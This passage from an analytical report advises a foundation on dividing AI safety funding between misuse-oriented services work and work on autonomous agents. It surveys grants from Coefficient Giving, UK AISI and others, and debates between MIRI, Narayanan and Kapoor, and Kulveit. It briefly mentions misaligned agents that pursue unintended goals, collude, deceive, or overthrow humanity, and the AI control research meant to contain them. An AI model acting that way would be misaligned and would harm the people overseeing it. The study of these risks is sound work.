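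A board that fears a permanent loss of control might reasonably use a gap of 500 or more. Almost any campaign would then look worthwhile, even though nobody could detect a change of 0.01 points. Published forecasts of AI's progress moved by far more than that within a few months in 2026. The foundation would do better to judge a campaign by results it can observe, such as whether a regulator adopted an approval rule and whether hospitals followed it.

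### Can safer agents speed up the shift?

The foundation's agent work may influence which world arrives. Patriquin quotes an AI researcher at the consulting firm KPMG who sees a widening "trust gap" between people and AI, and reports that major insurers have balked at covering AI-related losses. Patriquin also cites a RAND report for the claim that spending on trust and security encourages adoption.

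LawZero expects its system to evaluate what other AI systems do and block harmful actions. Such a product could persuade a cautious bank to stop approving each step an AI takes. Nobody has measured how large this effect is, and consultants and safety companies both benefit from the belief that a lack of trust is what holds customers back.

The calculation for influence also applies if agent work makes agents more likely. If the last unit of agent work raises the probability of agents by 0.1 points, the harm cancels that unit's whole benefit of 0.05. If every unit of agent work raises the probability by 0.05 points and the other numbers stay the same, the best split moves from 64/36 to about 40/60.

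But faster adoption can be worth accepting if agents become safer. Suppose safety work raises the probability of a future of agents from 40 to 50 percent but reduces the gap from 50 units to 35. The expected loss falls from 20 to 17.5. If the work reassures people without making agents safer, the gap stays at 50 and the expected loss rises to 25. The foundation could reduce that danger by paying independent testers to attack a guardrail before companies use it as a reason to remove human approval.

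## How do funders and researchers weigh the two worlds?

Funders already have to divide their money, though few describe the choice as one between AI services and AI agents. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and growing the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

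### What funders pay for

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may have bad aims, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress. Another $10 million will help start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

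Three of these grants, for alignment, control and mathematics, mainly prepare for an agentic world, while Epoch's measurements are robust work. By that count, agent work makes up $240 million of the $308 million, or 78 percent. But companies could use Redwood's control methods to limit what a service can do, and if the Redwood grant counts as robust, the share falls to 55 percent. Coefficient chose these examples to publicise, so they may not represent its overall spending.

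Coefficient Giving's earlier *Request for Proposals* (2025) leaned the same way. It offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas, motivated by concerns that agents near human level might develop goals nobody gave them and that safety methods might fail on systems far more capable than people. Seven of the areas concern model transparency, which is robust work. Only one, removing knowledge of subjects such as virology from a model, is mainly about misuse, and none is about liability. Coefficient acknowledged that the list favoured subjects its evaluators knew.

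Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, which had committed more than $150 million by the time of the 2026 post, would help more in a services world, although much of that work would be useful even without AI. Coefficient Giving has also invited proposals on governance, including evaluations and security standards, which would help in both worlds.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has separate programmes for the two kinds of danger. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round of alignment grants is worth more than £27 million. *Our priority research areas* lists two problems that applicants can choose between, both of which arise mainly in a future of AI agents: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

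The institute's funding for society's defences is smaller than its funding for alignment. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total, to protect systems such as hospitals and financial markets. UK AISI's *Grants* describes another fund for subjects including misuse and cyber-attacks, also with a limit of £200,000 per project. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the alignment money, according to the UK government, so the difference in size only partly reflects the government's priorities.

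Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, also concentrates on agents. It offered grants of up to $5 million each (Schmidt Sciences, 2026). The agenda for these grants, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (Schmidt Sciences, 2026), covers goals that models learn by mistake, tests that predict real behaviour, and ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

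The agenda also covers interacting agents. In June, Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announced a joint call with Google DeepMind and others that offers up to $10 million for research on this subject. The call, reposted in Technion's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), lists Drexler's 2019 report among the earlier work it builds on. The research could therefore help with linked services that begin to behave like an agent, as well as with agents that compete or collude.

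The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, comes closer to preparing for a services world. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba reports that the Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for biological defence, cybersecurity, model safety and research on AI's effects on young people. He writes that OpenAI's early team believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but he now considers alignment only one part of the task. The Foundation would gain financially if society became more willing to use AI, which is a reason to check its priorities, though not to dismiss them.

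Some grants can't be sorted into one world or the other by title. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million. One of them, from SecureBio, will test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. This project could fit either world, since a terrorist might assign such a task or an agent might pursue it for its own reasons.

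| Funder and programme | Size | Where it mainly fits | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, Resolution | $160 million | Agentic world | Better-aligned models would also make safer services |
| Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI | $68 million | Robust work | Measurement helps only if someone acts on it |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Agentic world | Some methods could limit misuse too |
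| UK AISI, resilience grants | At most £4 million | Services world | Hospitals and markets also need protection from agents |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | Up to $10 million | Agentic world | Linked services can fail in similar ways |
| Zaremba's programme at the OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | Mostly services world | The model safety grants may largely concern agents |
| Frontier Model Forum, 11 grants | Over $5 million | All three groups | Many titles fit more than one group |

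These programmes suggest that technical safety funders give more weight to agents than to services, but they are weak evidence of what the funders believe about the future. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient's staff estimate that most of the activities they want to see have no significant project behind them, mainly because promising applications don't arrive. An area may therefore receive little money because few people apply. Coefficient also says it hedges over when transformative AI will arrive, with one team planning for it within a few years and its other teams covering a range of timelines. A funder could hedge well in this way and still expect agents in every case.

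### Agents as the main danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the strongest claim about agents. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains their view that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. This claim doesn't depend on when someone builds it. A passage from their book, quoted in *Book Review*, explains why MIRI wanted work on the problem to begin long before it became an emergency.

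This position rests on the size of the harm. If an agentic world could end in human extinction, even a fairly small chance of such a world can justify spending most of a budget on it. But the same view could lead a funder away from alignment research. If alignment is so hard that another $160 million would barely improve the chance of solving it, the money might do more good in a campaign for delay. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* includes a remedy of this kind, delaying superintelligence everywhere until alignment is guaranteed. So people who agree about the harm can still disagree about the budget because they disagree about tractability, meaning how much good further work would do.

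According to a review in Lawfare, the case for extinction depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The third is especially important for a funder. If weaker agents cause serious accidents that people survive, researchers can learn from them and improve their methods. But if humanity can't recover from the first serious failure, researchers have to get the methods right without having seen them fail seriously.

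### Resilience through ordinary institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about timing and tractability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should aim to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. If he is right, institutions have time to adapt, and research on distant agents may address the wrong problems.

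Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, criticises attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands by controlling a single chokepoint, because nothing else stops someone who gets past it. Resilience spreads the defences across society, much as a city has building codes as well as fire engines. Zaremba similarly compares it to electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, breakers, independent testing and common standards.

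Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that central control of AI would concentrate power. If they are right, some preparation for an agentic world could do harm in a services world, whereas the foundation assumed in its basic calculation that such work would merely be useless there. This risk is greatest for restrictions on who may have powerful AI and hardly arises for research on detecting deception.

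The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to AI progress, and that people can manage the risk through control without alignment. In 2026, most ordinary businesses were adopting agents slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic, which supports the AI Futures Project's view.

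The foundation should not put everything into services, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the most likely path. They describe their forecast as the median outcome and do not attach probabilities to it. If the chance of agents is only 20 percent, the foundation's formula still gives agent work 20 of the 100 units.

Some resilience work would be useful in both worlds. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy, considering both agents and possible superintelligence. A hospital with good backups can recover whether a criminal or an agent deleted its records. Backups would help much less against the kind of system that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

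### Losing influence without a rogue agent

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a different danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and firms serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions may have less reason to respond to what people want. This could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or seizing power. Even if each employer and ministry has sensible reasons to use AI, their combined decisions can leave the public with little influence.

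Suppose a government raises 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages, and that automation cuts this to 10 percent. The government now has less financial reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. People may still have votes, but a government that no longer needs their labour may find it easier to ignore or weaken those votes. (The percentages are invented.)

On this view, a funder should expect more harm in a services world, because obedient services could displace people just as agents could. Suppose the foundation accepts this and values work on services as much as work on agents, rather than half as much. At a 40 percent chance of agents, the best split between agents and services then moves from 64/36 to 31/69. The split changes less if nobody knows how to prevent people from losing influence.

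Schmidt Sciences cites Kulveit and colleagues when it asks for methods that preserve human agency. It suggests measuring how much better people and AI do when they work together. This measure would show whether a tool helps its user, but it could miss the larger problem. A clerk may do better work with AI every year and still lose all bargaining power because her employer could manage without her.

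### Spreading the field's bets

In response to such disagreements, Krakovna (2017) argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that different teams should start from different assumptions, so that at least some teams would be right. These assumptions included how closely future AI would resemble the systems of 2017, and whether general AI would be a single system or a set of separately trained parts. Drexler had done most of the safety research on the possibility of separately trained parts, and Krakovna wanted more people to join him. She likewise valued MIRI's controversial research because no other group was working from the same combination of assumptions.

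Her argument depends on approaches failing for different reasons. Suppose one approach has a 30 percent chance of working, and a second team using it would raise this to 35 percent. A different approach has only a 15 percent chance, but its success is independent of the first. Funding both approaches gives a chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.85, or just over 40 percent, that at least one works. The weaker approach is therefore the better addition. If its chance were only 1 percent, it would add just 0.7 points, and the second team would be the better choice. (These numbers are illustrative.)

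Later defenders of uncorrelated bets argue that the case for them is stronger when money is plentiful, because funders then lose more by missing unusual projects than by backing a few bad ones. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) takes a similar view of open applications and expects a meaningful share of the fund's best grants to go to projects its staff would not have known to solicit. Krakovna mentioned choosing by lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. This would stop evaluators from always picking what they know, but it would also discard anything useful in their judgement.

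This position differs from the others mainly in its view of returns to further spending. Someone who believes that the tenth team on a popular approach achieves nearly as much as the first has little reason to diversify.

### Why one researcher should usually specialise

A field can divide its effort between misuse and agents without each researcher working on both. Suppose it takes a year to learn enough about either subject to do useful work. Over five years, two people who each specialise in a different subject do eight years of useful work between them, four on each subject. If both people learn both subjects, they do only six, three on each. Specialising therefore gets more done while keeping the same balance between subjects.

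A researcher also has to consider where other people already work. Suppose 80 researchers work on agents and 20 on services. If the chance of agents is 40 percent and the field's returns follow the foundation's formula, one more researcher on services adds 1.5 times as much as one more on agents. Even if she believes agents are the greater danger, she should then choose services unless she would be at least 1.5 times as good at research on agents.

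The future a researcher prepares for may never arrive, and she will then have spent years on work that nobody uses. Krakovna accepted that some research would go unused in this way. The loss is reasonable for the field but hard on the researcher, which is another reason for the foundation to offer long contracts.

### When funders copy or rely on one another

Whether the field prepares for both futures depends heavily on a few organisations. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a public list, shows expected spending for 2026 of about $1.8 billion in total, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice, but these errors are too small to explain the concentration. Separate donors may also follow the same advice. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, most of the capital that philanthropists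 hope to spend depends on a tiny number of advisers.

When funders share advice, they can all make the same mistake. Imagine ten funders with ten units each, in a world where the true chance of agents is 40 percent. If half of them believe it is 10 percent and half believe it is 70 percent, the field divides its units nearly evenly between services and agents, and its work is worth 9.9 out of a possible 10. If they all copy a funder who believes it is 10 percent, the field puts about 95 units into services and its work is worth only 7.6.

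Copying can do damage even when the shared estimate is right. If all ten funders adopt the 64/36 split, each has 3.6 units for services. A services team that needs ten units to keep going can't get enough from any one funder, so several would have to pool their money. If six funders instead put everything into agents and the other four put everything into services, the field would have a 60/40 split. That split is worth almost as much as 64/36, and any of the four could support the team alone.

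When funders expect someone else to support an area of research, it can go unfunded. In February 2026 the UK government announced that the Alignment Project would open a second round, and for a time UK AISI's research areas page listed summer 2026 as the expected date. According to the project's home page, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. A foundation that had relied on the second round to fund alignment research would have had to change its plans quickly.

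Funders can also make the opposite mistake. If services work is 20 units short and two funders each supply 20, the field ends up with 20 too many. Funders can avoid both mistakes by telling one another what they plan to support and what they will leave to others. Some already look for neglected work. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, supported underfunded areas such as American policy advocacy in 2025.

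### What evidence could settle

| Source of disagreement | Evidence that could narrow it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the shift | Permissions and usage records across many sectors | The choice of test for "most" AI work |
| Timing | Whether adoption outside AI companies speeds up | Uncertainty about sudden changes |
| Harm in each world | Incidents, and changes in people's wages and political influence | How to compare different kinds of harm |
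| Tractability | Whether safety methods keep working on more capable models | Doubt about systems that nobody has built |
| Returns to further spending | What the latest grants achieved compared with earlier ones | Results that take years to appear |

Evidence about timing is the easiest to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and their critics at the AI Futures Project also publish forecasts. The two sides could agree now on what AI adoption in hospitals or banks would look like in two years under each view. Coefficient Giving has both cut and added funding for this kind of work. It announced in its February 2026 *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, but its later grant to Epoch AI will help that organisation roughly triple its capacity.

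Evidence that safety problems are tractable will persuade some people more than others. A researcher who expects future AI to resemble today's models will be reassured if a method for detecting deception works on several generations of them. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of those results and still expect the method to fail on a system that is smarter than its testers. The answer to Krakovna's question about how similar future systems will be to current ones therefore affects how much anyone should learn from present experiments.

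No experiment can decide how bad it would be for people to live comfortably but have no say in how their society is run. Some would consider that nearly as bad as extinction, while others would accept it in exchange for good health and plenty. People also disagree about how much weight to give this year's fraud victims relative to future generations who may never be born. A board that treats these as disputes about forecasts will keep asking for data that cannot resolve them. It could instead ask each member how many present harms would have to be prevented to justify giving up a small reduction in the chance of permanent loss of control, and then calculate how much the answers change the division of effort.
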